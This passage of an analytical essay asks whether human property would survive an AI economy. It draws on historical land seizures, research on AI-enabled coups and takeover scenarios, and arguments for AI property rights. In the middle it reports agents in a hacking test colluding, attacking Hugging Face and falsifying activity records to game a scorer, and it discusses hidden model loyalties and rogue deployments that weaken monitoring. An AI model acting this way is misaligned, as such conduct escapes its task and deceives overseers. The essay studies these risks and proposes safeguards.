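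Both governments were also secure. Neither needed to recruit peasants for a civil war on its own territory, so neither had a reason to hold struggle meetings. The landlords were in no position to fight either. In Taiwan, Nationalist troops had killed thousands of people after an uprising in 1947, including many from the local elite, and the memory of those killings probably did as much as the bonds to keep landlords quiet.

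China's Communists were firmly in power by 1951 and still paid landlords nothing, so security can't be the whole explanation. Non-communist governments could also pay very little. In 1919, newly independent Estonia took 1,065 manors, covering 58% of the country's farmland, mostly from a German-speaking minority that had depended on the fallen Russian Empire. It settled compensation years later, at a small fraction of the land's value. Landlords seem to have received most when the new rulers wanted private property to survive and regarded the landlords as citizens.

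### How well landlords match owners in an AI economy

The landlords' history strongly supports the claim that a land title is worth little once whoever enforced it is gone. Russian and Chinese landlords had valid deeds, but they usually got land back only where a friendly army recaptured the village. The couple's entry in the land registry would protect them no better than those deeds did if the state fell or its police began taking orders from somebody else.

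Some evidence also suggests that living on rent attracts hostility. Russian peasants burned manor houses in 1905 without any help from the Bolsheviks. But in China the hostility often took a lot of organising, and party workers had to coach villagers to complain. In the south, where clans owned much of the land and tenants might be the landlord's relatives, party workers sometimes struggled to persuade poor peasants that anyone should lose land. Tenants don't automatically hate their landlords, though a new government may find it easy to teach them to.

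Landlords did more than collect rent. Some Russian estates were large commercial farms, which is why the 1917 decree kept orchards, nurseries and other specialised farms whole. Chinese landlords lent money and seed, and private credit in the villages shrank after they were gone. Landlords were dispossessed even though removing them did some economic harm. Humans who no longer produce would contribute even less than landlords did, so on this point the comparison may make them look safer than they would be.

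In some respects, the landlords' history may make people who no longer produce look less safe than they are. Lenin and Mao needed peasants to fight for them, and land was the most attractive thing they had to offer. An AI system that already commanded machines wouldn't need to win anyone's support, and it might have no ideology that condemned unearned income. It would need some other motive to seize property, such as wanting the land or energy for itself.

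China's landlords were also only about 4% of rural households, so the party could promise their land to well over half of the village. If nearly everyone stopped working, non-producing owners would be almost the entire human population, and no human majority could be turned against them. But if Trammell and Patel are right that a few families would end up with nearly everything, the rest of humanity might have good reason to expropriate those families. The couple could then be in a position closer to the tenants' than to the landlords'. They would gain from a redistribution at first, but a state strong enough to expropriate the richest families could later take the couple's property too, as China's did with the peasants' fields.

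### How far the families recovered

Even very harsh revolutions didn't completely erase family advantages. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), the economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues combined Chinese land reform records with modern surveys. They found that the revolution leveled incomes and education for a generation, but that the grandchildren of the old rural elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have spent about 11% longer in school. The researchers attribute this to skills and values passed down in families, and to kinship networks that survived the revolution.

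A study of Hungarian surnames by Paweł Bukowski, Gregory Clark and colleagues similarly found that families with high-status names lost their advantage slowly under communism, at about the same rate as after it ended. Rendle describes how a family could pass on some of its advantage. At Bogoroditsk, one of the young Golitsyns learned French from his grandmother and had other lessons from an aunt, while the adults put on plays and ran reading circles for the town.

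The recovery was small compared with the loss. Before land reform, a person in a Chinese landlord household had about 30 times as much land as a poor peasant. Two generations later, the families had a 16% lead in income, which is a real advantage, but they hadn't regained their estates. The figures also leave out anyone who died before having children.

A landlord's granddaughter could do well because schools rewarded her habits and employers wanted her skills. Like the samurai who found new careers, she relied on demand for human work. If AI replaced human labour, dispossessed families could no longer recover this way.

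The other way to recover property was for a later government to return it. After communist rule ended, Czechoslovakia gave many confiscated buildings and fields back to former owners or their heirs, some of whom had waited more than forty years. Estonia returned property that the Soviet Union had nationalised from 1940 onwards, but not the manors that its own assembly had taken in 1919.

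## Sudden takeover when machines do the work and the enforcing

The land seizures in Russia, China and North Vietnam needed many peasants to occupy the estates, soldiers to hold the district and clerks to draw up the new lists. In a country that had automated its army and its offices, machines could do all of this work. Takeover means capturing the means of enforcement, which are the armed forces and police, the courts, the land and share registries, and the payment systems. After a takeover, existing property titles hold only if the new power chooses to honor them, and the landlords in those three countries lost theirs.

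Those who seize power may well want to protect private property. After the coup of 1973, Chile's military government gave many farms and firms back to owners who had lost them under the previous government. But the Ethiopian officers who deposed their emperor in 1974 nationalised all farmland the following year, along with every house in the towns except the one a family lived in, so families lost any flat they rented out.

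Misaligned AI systems might take over for themselves, or a small group of people might take over using AI systems that obeyed them. The group would probably want obedience and protection from punishment as well as wealth, and it might keep enforcing property law for its supporters. Misaligned AI systems might take over to get land or energy, or just so that people could no longer switch them off.

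A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. One commenter on the paper argues that such a group would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take the power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the machines and couldn't easily have other people supervise them.

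### Why coups fail

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, explains the danger to Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, starting with coups that don't involve AI. About half of those fail. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 230 failed.

Plotters usually begin with a small part of the army, so the outcome depends on what everyone else does. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters therefore head for the radio station to make their success look certain, so that few units will resist. Otherwise, their support may vanish within hours.

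In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle ordered soldiers in a broadcast not to obey the generals. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within a week.

Civilians can also refuse to cooperate with a takeover. When a naval brigade occupied Berlin in March 1920 and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, the regular army declined to fight the rebels. But millions of workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days.

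Soldiers' refusal to obey doesn't reliably stop a crackdown, because a government with a large army needs only enough units that will shoot. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the party found other commanders.

### Doing without accomplices

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could let plotters seize power with fewer people. A head of state might have military robots built to obey him personally instead of the law. With enough of them, he could ignore an election result without any officer's help.

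Plotters could also hide a system's true loyalty. Someone senior at an AI company might train a model to serve him in ways that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal. If the company used that model to help build later models, those models could inherit the loyalty, and an army that bought them would unknowingly be deploying systems that serve him.

The other danger Davidson and colleagues describe is exclusive access. If AI became much better than people at strategy, hacking and weapons design, the few who controlled the best system would have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that nobody else could hire and that wouldn't leak their plans. Davidson and colleagues also point out that the machine force needn't be as large as the human army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a capital while other units stood aside.

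If robot soldiers all run copies of one model, the odds that some units refuse to join a coup change. Suppose a coup needs ten human army units, and each has an 80% chance of obeying an illegal order, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten units of robots running the same model would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all ten obey would be close to 80%. The 11% figure is too low for real human units because officers watch one another, as Singh describes, so their choices aren't independent. Copying can also help the defenders, because if the shared model reliably refused illegal orders, the plotters would lose the whole army at once.

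### Years of peace first

For a long time, the couple might receive their dividends, have their contracts enforced by courts and face no threat to their house. Meanwhile, governments and companies could hand control to machines for ordinary reasons.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several stories of this kind, in all of which nearly all humans die. In one, governments replace soldiers with drones to save lives and money, then let AI systems command the fleets because people react too slowly. In another, robots become legal persons and outnumber humans as workers, customers and voters. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for farming, and the people who protest have no economic or political power left. In a third, robotics companies defend themselves with their own machines, and their staff become more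 loyal to the company than to the country. The paper presents these stories as possibilities, not forecasts. Some of its dates look early, such as robots overtaking people in almost all remaining jobs around 2030.

Anyone planning a takeover would have good reason to leave the couple alone during those years. Suppose success is worth 100 to the plotter, failure costs 300 because people would shut it down or imprison it, and continued peace is worth 0. With a probability of success *p*, an attempt pays on average only if

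100*p* > 300(1 − *p*),

which means *p* has to be above 75%. While people still staff the army, *p* might be 10%, so the plotter does nothing. It rises as machines take over their posts. A friendly AI system would also do nothing, so thirty peaceful years wouldn't help the couple to tell the two apart.

Real plotters are less patient than this. An AI system that expected its developers to retrain it next month, or an ageing general who feared a rival, might act at 20%. A failed early attempt would warn everyone else.

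In *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines AI systems that first grow rich. CCF stands for Compute-Centric Framework, Davidson's forecast of very fast AI progress without a sudden leap. People hand most of the economy to millions of AI systems whose goals only roughly match human goals. These systems earn money and perhaps soon own more than people do. They obey the law because they have many different goals and find a shared legal order useful.

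Humans in this scenario resemble Native Americans in the United States today, who are poor and have little influence but keep some land, legal rights and self-government. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped Alexander with the scenarios, gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

In a darker version, people are safe at first because they could do enough damage that fighting them isn't worthwhile. That protection weakens as AI systems gain control of the factories and perhaps the armed forces. In the seizure condition, R, the cost of overcoming resistance, falls each year while every property title remains valid. Alexander compares this with Native American leaders who invited British or French troops into their conflicts, often because a rival had already done so. The leaders could see where this was leading but couldn't coordinate to stop it.

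He also doubts that AI systems would stay as varied as the hopeful scenario requires. Three to ten companies might each train one main model, and each model's copies could share the same values and act almost as a single organism. These groups of copies might make treaties with each other, but they would have little need for the courts and elections that protect human minorities. Most of this could happen within three or four years.

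### What could happen before full replacement

Some steps in these scenarios require labour-replacing AI, and others could happen while most people still have jobs.

| Step | What it would take | Possible before full replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a loyalty in an AI model | Influence over one company's training | Yes |
| Replacing a plotter's human staff | AI better than human planners and hackers | Yes |
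| Seizing a capital | A small machine force, and an army that stands aside | Probably |
| Running courts, tax offices and registries against officials' wishes | AI already doing most of the office work | Perhaps, since offices may be automated before factories |
| Surviving a general strike | Machines that run power, food and transport | Only when replacement is nearly complete |
| Keeping AI systems going without any people | Machines that make and repair chips, power stations and robots | No |

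A human clique could therefore act earlier than misaligned AI systems that wanted to do without people, because the clique could still hire people. It would also have to keep them willing to work, which Kapp couldn't do. Fully replacing workers matters more for how long a takeover would last than for how soon it could happen. A ruler whose machines grow the food and guard the palace wouldn't have to bargain with strikers, however unpopular he became.

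### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) joined a hacking attack without being told to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each one to work alone. Some agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The investigation was done for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's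 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to run experiments that would teach the group something but could ruin their own tasks, and some agreed and crashed. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

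Very few agents refused. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. They did so to help their "peers" and because they thought the group's research would be useful, despite recognising that taking part was unethical and outside their task. One agent declined because it considered the activity malicious. This is worrying for anyone who hopes machine soldiers would refuse an illegal order, as the conscripts in Algeria did, although these agents had trained for tests and not for military service.

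The agents had a narrow aim. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that they could already produce the answers by cheating and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that their cheating would look legitimate. They expected the scorer to check how they got each answer, but OpenAI hadn't set up that check. About 7% of the agents in the investigators' sample falsified parts of their activity records, in what seemed to be small tests.

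The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and their teamwork sometimes broke down into conflict. The attack faded after many of their runs, including those of its main coordinators, ended early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models to become similarly capable soon.

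The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. They didn't study whether the agents under investigation would have done worse harm in other circumstances. OpenAI agreed the scope with them and could redact non-public information. A reader of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised the company for imposing such restrictive terms. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

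Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, gives her personal view of the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months the best agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Such a group could bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. If the company kept handing over its work, the agents might come to control the development of future AI, and by then governments and armed forces might depend entirely on those systems.

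There is no agreed scale for measuring "50%", and the second half of the path to takeover is very different from the first. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. They had no weapons, and breaking into a company's servers is much easier than getting a country's soldiers and tax officials to obey. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway.

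The attack is strong evidence that agents can coordinate, which is one step in a takeover, because separate agents formed a large working group that nobody had designed. It is much weaker evidence that agents would hide from people for months or want anything that lasted beyond the test. One reader of Cotra's essay asked whether the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. If so, they would have had no reason to take over a country, though an agent with a longer task might.

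### Reasons to doubt a takeover

AI systems from different companies might restrain one another, but the July attack didn't test this. The agents ran on several models, all from OpenAI. Nobody knows whether a rival's agents would have joined or reported them.

The time it takes to build robots is another obstacle. The world has roughly 20 million active-duty soldiers. Someone who started with 100,000 capable robots and doubled the number every year would need nearly eight years to match them, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the factories. But a coup only requires control of one capital and of the machines the state has already bought, so slow production protects a country much better against an independent robot force than against the capture of its own machines.

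People still control the most destructive weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American launch system also requires several officers to act together, which guards against a rogue officer but not against the president, who has sole authority to order a launch.

A general whose maps, reports and warnings all come from AI systems might still have as little real control as the couple have over a company with AI managers. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that people don't lose control just by delegating, since they may keep the power to decide, to replace the systems and to change the arrangement. An army could test whether it has kept control by trying to operate for a month without its main AI supplier.

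If people owned only 1% of the economy, they would probably still have the legal right to tax, retrain or shut down AI systems. That right would be worth much more than their property, and a takeover might be aimed at it. AI systems may well have no reason to seize the couple's house, because they could become far richer by trading honestly than by fighting over the last 1%. However, a small share isn't safe just because it is small, since seizing it may take so little effort that even a small gain is worth it.

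The objection is weaker for a human clique, because people have seized power to avoid prison, settle scores or impose a religion.

### Keeping several people in command of force

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against the decree. Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not complied, though Yoon denied giving that order. Robots that obeyed the president promptly might have cleared the building before the vote.

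One remedy is to require several people to approve any use of machine forces inside the country. Suppose five officials each hold a key, any three can authorise a deployment, and each has a 10% chance of joining a plot. If their choices are independent, there is about a 0.9% chance that at least three would join, compared with 10% for a single commander. The rule would also rarely block a legitimate order. If each official were unreachable 10% of the time, at least three would still be available more than 99% of the time.

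Keeping the key-holders independent is difficult. A president who appoints all five may choose allies, so the keys should go to people who owe their jobs to different institutions, such as the courts, parliament and the regional governments. Governments would also resist any rule that slowed them down against a foreign enemy, and might insist on an exception for emergencies, which plotters would then exploit by declaring one.

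Davidson and colleagues also want developers to build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and armed forces to buy from several suppliers. Using different models would restore some of the independence that human units have. But a machine that follows the law could also enforce harmful laws. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and a strictly law-abiding robot might have enforced all of them.

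Misaligned AI systems are a harder problem, because the keys would be useless if those systems controlled the software that checked the keys. Alexander describes a proposal to find such systems early by having a company or government reward any AI system that admits to being misaligned. If the plotter in the earlier example could get something worth 20 by confessing, an attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 80%, instead of 75%. Kokotajlo's main worry was that people would break their promise of a reward, and an AI system that expected this would stay quiet.

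Governments could keep human guards at data centres and robot depots, with manual power switches that aren't connected to any network. These controls wouldn't depend on the machines being honest, though plotters could still threaten, bribe or deceive the guards. If plotters needed a few thousand people to cooperate, a country would regain some of the protection it had when its soldiers could refuse orders.

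## Whether AI systems would have reasons to respect human property

Assadi grants almost everything that would make the couple easy to dispossess: AI systems do all the useful work, people live purely off what they own, and the AI systems could win a fight. He still expects AI systems to leave human property alone, provided that they own property themselves. Taking everything that humans own would make property in general less secure, and an AI system with savings and trading partners would lose from that. His argument relies almost entirely on one term in the seizure condition, N, the value of lost trust.

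He would give property rights only to AI systems that pursue fairly consistent goals from one situation to the next. These systems could earn wages, refuse work and buy shares, land or bonds. Nobody could own them, though people could still own everything else, including the companies that supply chips and data.

### The fear of being next

On AXRP, Assadi argues that AI systems would feel threatened if somebody robbed humans, who produce nothing. He imagines three types of system: weak, medium and strong. If they took human property because humans had become useless, the weak type would realise that better systems would one day make it useless too, and that its savings could then be taken for the same reason. The medium type would reason the same way about the strong one, and the strong one about its successors.

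Suppose a group of AI systems holds 20 units of wealth and has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete. It thinks that a seizure of human property would raise its own risk of being robbed after that by 40 percentage points. Its expected loss from the precedent is

20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.

The group gains from the seizure only if its share of human wealth is more than 4 units. If humans own 30 units and ten groups would split them equally, each would get 3, so the group would do better by abstaining. With six groups, each would get 5, so the group would gain from the seizure.

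| Situation | Group's wealth | Chance of obsolescence | Added risk of being robbed | Expected loss | Does a cut of 3 tempt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 20 | 50% | 40 points | 4 | No |
| Expects upgrades to keep it useful | 20 | 10% | 40 points | 0.8 | Yes |
| Expects seizures to stop at humans | 20 | 50% | 5 points | 0.5 | Yes |
| Has become much richer | 100 | 50% | 40 points | 20 | No |

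The last row supports Assadi. AI owners have more to lose from a bad precedent and less to gain from robbing people as they grow richer and the human share shrinks. Dilution would then make the couple safer from a seizure. But robbing a tiny and very different minority might frighten other owners less, which would reduce the added risk to the AI owners.

The timing of the loss also matters. If the group expects to become obsolete in 50 years and discounts the future at 5% a year, a loss of 4 counts for about 0.35 today. If the group's wealth also grows by 5% a year, that growth cancels the discount.

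The calculation also assumes that the seizure depends on this group's choice. If the other groups are going to rob humans whatever this group does, the precedent will exist anyway, and the group does better to take its 3 units. *The case for AI property rights* describes secure property as a focal point in a coordination game, meaning a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it. That seems right, but it means the couple's safety depends on what AI systems expect of each other, which could change quickly.

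### AI systems that expect to stay useful

A type of AI system that never expects to become obsolete would expect to lose nothing by taking human property, so even a tiny share of human wealth would tempt it. Filan, who hosts AXRP, asks about a world where the best possible AI systems do 60% of the work, weaker ones do 40% and humans do none. Assadi answers that the weaker systems would fear losing their property next and might strike or demand higher wages. The best systems could probably survive that, but they might lose more than they gained from the humans.

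Filan replies that the top type could also rob the weaker systems and run copies of itself on their computers. Human conquerors can't turn the land they seize into copies of themselves. Assadi points out that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so the weaker systems could destroy their data centres before losing them. The economy might also always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, in which case the robbers would have to build replacements. But Filan notes that owners would guard valuable computers better, and both men treat the question as open.

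It's also unclear that any type of AI system would have to become obsolete, since developers might keep upgrading a system instead of replacing it. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan thinks AI systems would be far easier to improve because developers can design them for it. If upgrades did let people keep up, those people would be producing again, so Assadi's reply doesn't help anyone who isn't upgraded.

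Progress could also stop one day because nobody can build a better system out of the same materials. Assadi expects the economy to keep changing even then, because fashions and ways of organising companies change, and the systems that are best at making this year's toy may be wrong for next year's. He also suggests, without relying on it, that some AI systems might want to retire and live on their savings. An AI system that planned to become a rentier would have a reason to protect rentiers, but companies that build AI systems to work would prefer systems that don't want to retire.

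### Drawing the line at humans

AI systems could take property from humans and agree not to take it from each other. That agreement would reassure them only if they believed humans had been robbed for being human rather than for being useless, since an AI system could become useless too.

Assadi sees no special reason for AI systems to divide the world into humans and AIs. Most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and firms that mix people and AI systems would have interests that cut across this division. He thinks denying AI systems rights would make the division much more obvious. Enslaved people who rebelled sometimes treated all free people as the enemy, and in 1804 Haiti's first ruler after independence, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

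AI systems might also coordinate so well that they no longer need general property rules. *The case for AI property rights* points to two problems from bargaining theory that intelligence alone doesn't remove. Each side hides information that would weaken its position, and neither can guarantee that it will keep its promises. Showing each other their code might not help much, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Two groups could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

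Filan suggests that AI systems could run accurate simulations of each other. Assadi agrees that this would be valuable, since anyone choosing a business partner would like to see first how that person behaves in a thousand invented situations. An AI system that could predict its allies this well could join them in seizing human property with much less fear that they would take its own property next. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can organise themselves, though they all came from one company and had no property to protect from each other.

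Filan worries that AI systems might not respect human property, since humans don't extend property rights to ants. Assadi answers that ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. He thinks humans' ability to understand trade is enough to protect them, even if they don't understand the AI systems, just as a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon without understanding how Amazon works.

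Pigs are a harder case for Assadi, because they don't want to die and people kill them anyway. If people reasoned from precedent, they would spare pigs in the hope that more capable AI systems would later spare humans. Assadi says that pigs don't take part in any reciprocal rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how future AI systems might treat them. But people who work on AI risk have thought about this a great deal, and Filan observes that most of them still eat meat. They may doubt that the precedent would matter, and AI systems might doubt it too.

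### A chain of seizures

Even if a seizure would be irrational for every group of AI systems, one of them might start it by mistake. Filan imagines that each AI system has a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. If 139 independent groups each have that chance, the probability that at least one starts is

1 − 0.995¹³⁹ ≈ 50%.

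This is the compounding Caplan describes, but across groups instead of generations. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" but thinks AI systems might police each other to protect the wider system. If this policing stopped nine in ten chains before they spread, the probability would fall to about 7%. But it would have to be quick and use few resources, and the AI systems doing it would need to care about a theft from people who could offer them nothing in return.

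The assumption that the groups act independently could be wrong in either direction. Groups built from the same model might all make the same mistake, so 139 groups could amount to five or six separate chances. They could also all decide to seize human property at the same time, leaving nobody to police them.

### The game between humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make a more formal argument for AI property rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They model humans and misaligned AI systems as two players who can attack each other or leave each other alone. The AI systems have roughly human ability and could win or lose a fight. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching the AI systems off or retraining them counts as one. The payoffs below are for a world where AI systems have no rights.

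| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans leave AI systems alone** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other also attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have received 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

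The law gives a company and its AI system reasons to attack each other. The company owns the system and loses money whenever the system pursues its own goals, so it wants to retrain or replace it. The system expects this and has a reason to resist. It also expects courts, police and perhaps the army to side with the company, which gives it a reason to act against people unconnected to the company. Threatening to punish the system does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

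Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make them work, but would have to treat them a little better. In one version, obedient AI systems get 1,500 and humans get 3,500, and neither side wants to attack. But this solution is fragile. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give AI systems the 1,000 they need and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI systems alone. AI systems would also doubt the promise, because humans would always lose something by keeping it.

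Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, since no court would survive an attack to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI system trades a vaccine for computing power. Salib and Goldstein assume that each such exchange gives both sides 3 units. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a surprise attack. AI systems also need property rights to keep what they earn, and the right to sue people who damage them.

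Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if each side discounts the future by a fraction *d* per exchange, an endless series of exchanges is worth

3 / *d*.

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. At a discount rate of 5% a year, daily exchanges are worth about 22,000 in total. Monthly exchanges of the same size are worth about 740, so no number of them would make peace more valuable than a surprise attack.

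Rights also leave mutual attack as a possible outcome. If one side is sure that the other will attack, it still does better to attack and get 1,000 than to trade and get nothing. But with rights, peace becomes stable too, as long as each side trusts the other enough. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice when the other side has more than a one in six chance of being peaceful. If it is worth 6,000, that chance has to be above one in two.

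Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict in modern times. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The second result is closer to Assadi's argument, because the participants had a financial stake in the region and weren't selling their labour. But both results involve people of roughly equal ability.

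### What people would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if humans had nothing to trade, the game would no longer protect them, and AI systems would again do best by seizing their resources. People could sell land and computers for a while, but then they would have only their work to offer. Cooperation also requires that the game's end be uncertain. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would want to attack just before it, then just before the one before that, and so on back to the start, so they would never cooperate.

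They expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think. Suppose a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She could earn $500 from legal work in that time, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do the return. An AI system that was better than people at everything might hire them for the same reason, if its computing time was worth more in other uses.

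Whether AI systems would have reasons to respect human property depends on what they are short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI system that is short of chips could hire them and pay them in food and energy. If it is short of energy, hiring people makes no sense, because they use energy less efficiently than its machines do. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let humans starve.

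Trade gives AI systems no reason to respect the property of owners who no longer produce, because by definition nobody needs to buy their work. Salib and Goldstein's argument covers the period before full replacement, and Assadi's is meant to cover what comes after. The two arguments might connect if trade lasted long enough for AI systems to become dependent on the property system. The owners would then be relying on AI systems to keep respecting property out of habit, after the original reason for doing so had gone.

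Salib and Goldstein also mention in a footnote that humans could set up a system to destroy valuable resources automatically if AI systems took over. This would reduce what AI systems could gain from a takeover without requiring anyone to work. It would also be extremely dangerous, since a false alarm could destroy the resources people live on.

### Giving AI systems a stake

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who wrote with Trammell, makes a political case for the same idea. He argues that people's shares and transfer income will be worth something only if AI systems accept the laws behind them, and that AI systems will accept those laws only if it suits them. He wants countries to bring AI systems into their economies early, honour contracts with them and treat them decently.

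Timing is central to Patel's proposal because humans now own the chips, the factories and the money, and early AI systems will still need human labor. A group of AI systems could try to build its own economy in a desert, but it would grow more slowly than rivals that leased existing factories and obeyed the law. He thinks this disadvantage would keep most AI systems within the existing economy and its laws, unless governments made the terms too harsh.

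He compares the result to the way American workers support the old. Someone with a six-figure salary gives roughly a fifth of it to older people, many of whom are richer. The worker pays because leaving the country or becoming an outlaw would be worse, but might do either if the tax were 99%. The comparison shows that a productive group can support an unproductive one without loving it. But AI systems might lack the family ties and the expectation of growing old that also lead workers to support pensioners.

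Patel also points out that laws written for an eighteenth-century country now govern companies like Apple. But people run those companies, which need human staff and customers, so they are weak evidence that the same laws could govern AI systems that need neither.

### What conquerors left to the conquered

Assadi argues that even conquerors with much better technology rarely took everything. Four of his examples test whether stronger groups respect weaker groups' property, and historians' accounts of them only partly support him.

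Assadi contrasts two American policies towards the Cherokee, who lived in and around Georgia. Thomas Jefferson, president from 1801 to 1809, wanted them to take up modern farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. Andrew Jackson, president from 1829 to 1837, abandoned the treaties and forced them west. Assadi calls Jackson's policy irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and fight.

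Historians see less difference between the two presidents. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Indian claims to land there once it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The next year, Jefferson wrote in a private letter that he hoped influential Indians would run up debts at government trading posts and sell land to repay them. The anthropologist Anthony Wallace argues in *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999) that such policies prepared the way for removal. Even the policy that Assadi prefers would have taken about nine tenths of the land. If AI systems treated the retired couple this way, they might work out how little the couple needs and take the rest.

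The Cherokee had also joined the American property system about as fully as an outside group could. By 1828 they had a written constitution, courts, a newspaper and commercial farms, some of them worked by enslaved people. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but Georgia still gave their land to white citizens by lottery. In 1838 the army began to force out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

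Breaking the treaties led to war with the Seminole of Florida, who fought removal from 1835 to 1842. The war killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost the government more than $30 million. But white Americans' own property didn't become less secure. The historian Claudio Saunt shows in *Unworthy Republic* (2020) that northern investors put money into land taken from southern tribes. They seem to have understood the precedent as applying only to Indians. Assadi thinks AI systems would struggle to make that kind of distinction.

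Tasmania is the hardest case for Assadi to explain away. British colonists arrived in 1803, wanted the grasslands for sheep and destroyed Aboriginal society within about 30 years. The historian Nicholas Clements estimates that the fighting of the 1820s and early 1830s killed more than 200 colonists and at least 600 Aboriginal people. The government then moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Assadi attributes the destruction to an enormous gap in technology and to the lack of a shared legal system or any Aboriginal authority to negotiate with.

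Other evidence contradicts the last point. George Augustus Robinson, the government's agent, held talks with the remaining bands and persuaded them to stop fighting, and the historian Henry Reynolds argues that they left their land under a verbal agreement that the colony then broke. Assadi also describes the Tasmanians as basically extinct, but around 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Many trace their families to Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands, though Assadi doubts many of the other claims to Tasmanian ancestry.

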